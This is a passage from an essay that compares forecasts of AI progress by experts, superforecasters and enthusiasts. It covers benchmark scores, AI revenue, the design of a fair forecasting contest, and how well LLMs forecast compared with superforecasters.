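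The forecasters did well on benchmarks overall, and faulty problems may partly explain their one overestimate, a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the test's problems had errors, so it doubted that these had limited scores to about 80%. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in at least 16% of the problems. Between them, models had solved 87% of all the problems, so a score above 80% was still possible, but 88% was a very ambitious forecast for a test with so many faults.

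The enthusiasts overestimated how fast public concern would grow and greatly underestimated how fast revenue would. The survey's old starting figure only partly explains the revenue error, since tripling in a year from the right figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

The first half of the summary is therefore right about many experts and superforecasters, especially on mathematics and exams before 2026, but it doesn't hold for robustness to altered images. The second half fits driving, radiology and the speed of AI research better than it fits AI sales. Customers can pay for AI long before they reorganise their work around it, so revenue can rise quickly while employment hardly changes.

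Belief in short timelines also didn't make people better forecasters. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The sample is too small to settle whose forecasts were more accurate. Most of the resolved questions concern benchmarks, and one improvement in language models can raise many scores at once. The organisers often chose benchmarks that models were bad at, which left forecasters more room to underestimate progress than to overestimate it. Few forecasts about jobs have been resolved, and the famous ones are remembered partly because they were wrong.

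### What a fair contest would need

For their forecasts to be compared, both sides would have to give probabilities for the same events by the same dates. The events should include test scores and effects in the world, such as how many radiologists hospitals employ per scan. People who demand a harder demonstration seldom say when they expect a machine to succeed at it, so they have fewer chances to be wrong.

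The two sides should also choose the questions together, focusing on those where their probabilities differ. Suppose enthusiasts give each of ten independent events a 70% chance, sceptics give each a 30% chance, and seven happen. This outcome is (0.7/0.3)⁴ ≈ 30 times as likely under the enthusiasts' forecasts as under the sceptics'. The evidence is much weaker if all ten events depend on one new model.

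People on both sides need to check the wording of forecasting questions. After the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, readers found that one question had asked panelists to forecast how the panel would later judge AI progress, while the report treated the answers as forecasts of the progress itself. The institute corrected this, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The judges should also be independent. One criterion in *Hurtling through 2026*, a set of personal forecasts, is an AI-made text adventure that the forecaster considers as good as a particular existing game, and two AI models gave the first verdict.

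Even a contest like this could miss the main disagreement. The economist Ege Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away, and someone who thinks benchmarks mean little for real work can believe that without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried out a way to test this disagreement. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what several hypothetical test results would each imply for AI progress and society. If one of those results later occurs, the organisers can check whether the predicted consequences follow.

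*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. The best model in the paper's comparison, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, modestly worse than the superforecasters'. In 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters were still ahead, though Good Judgment sells their forecasts and has an interest in saying so. Cowen's predicted date will have been too early if superforecasters are still ahead in 2028, and Silver's too late if a model passes them long before 2035.
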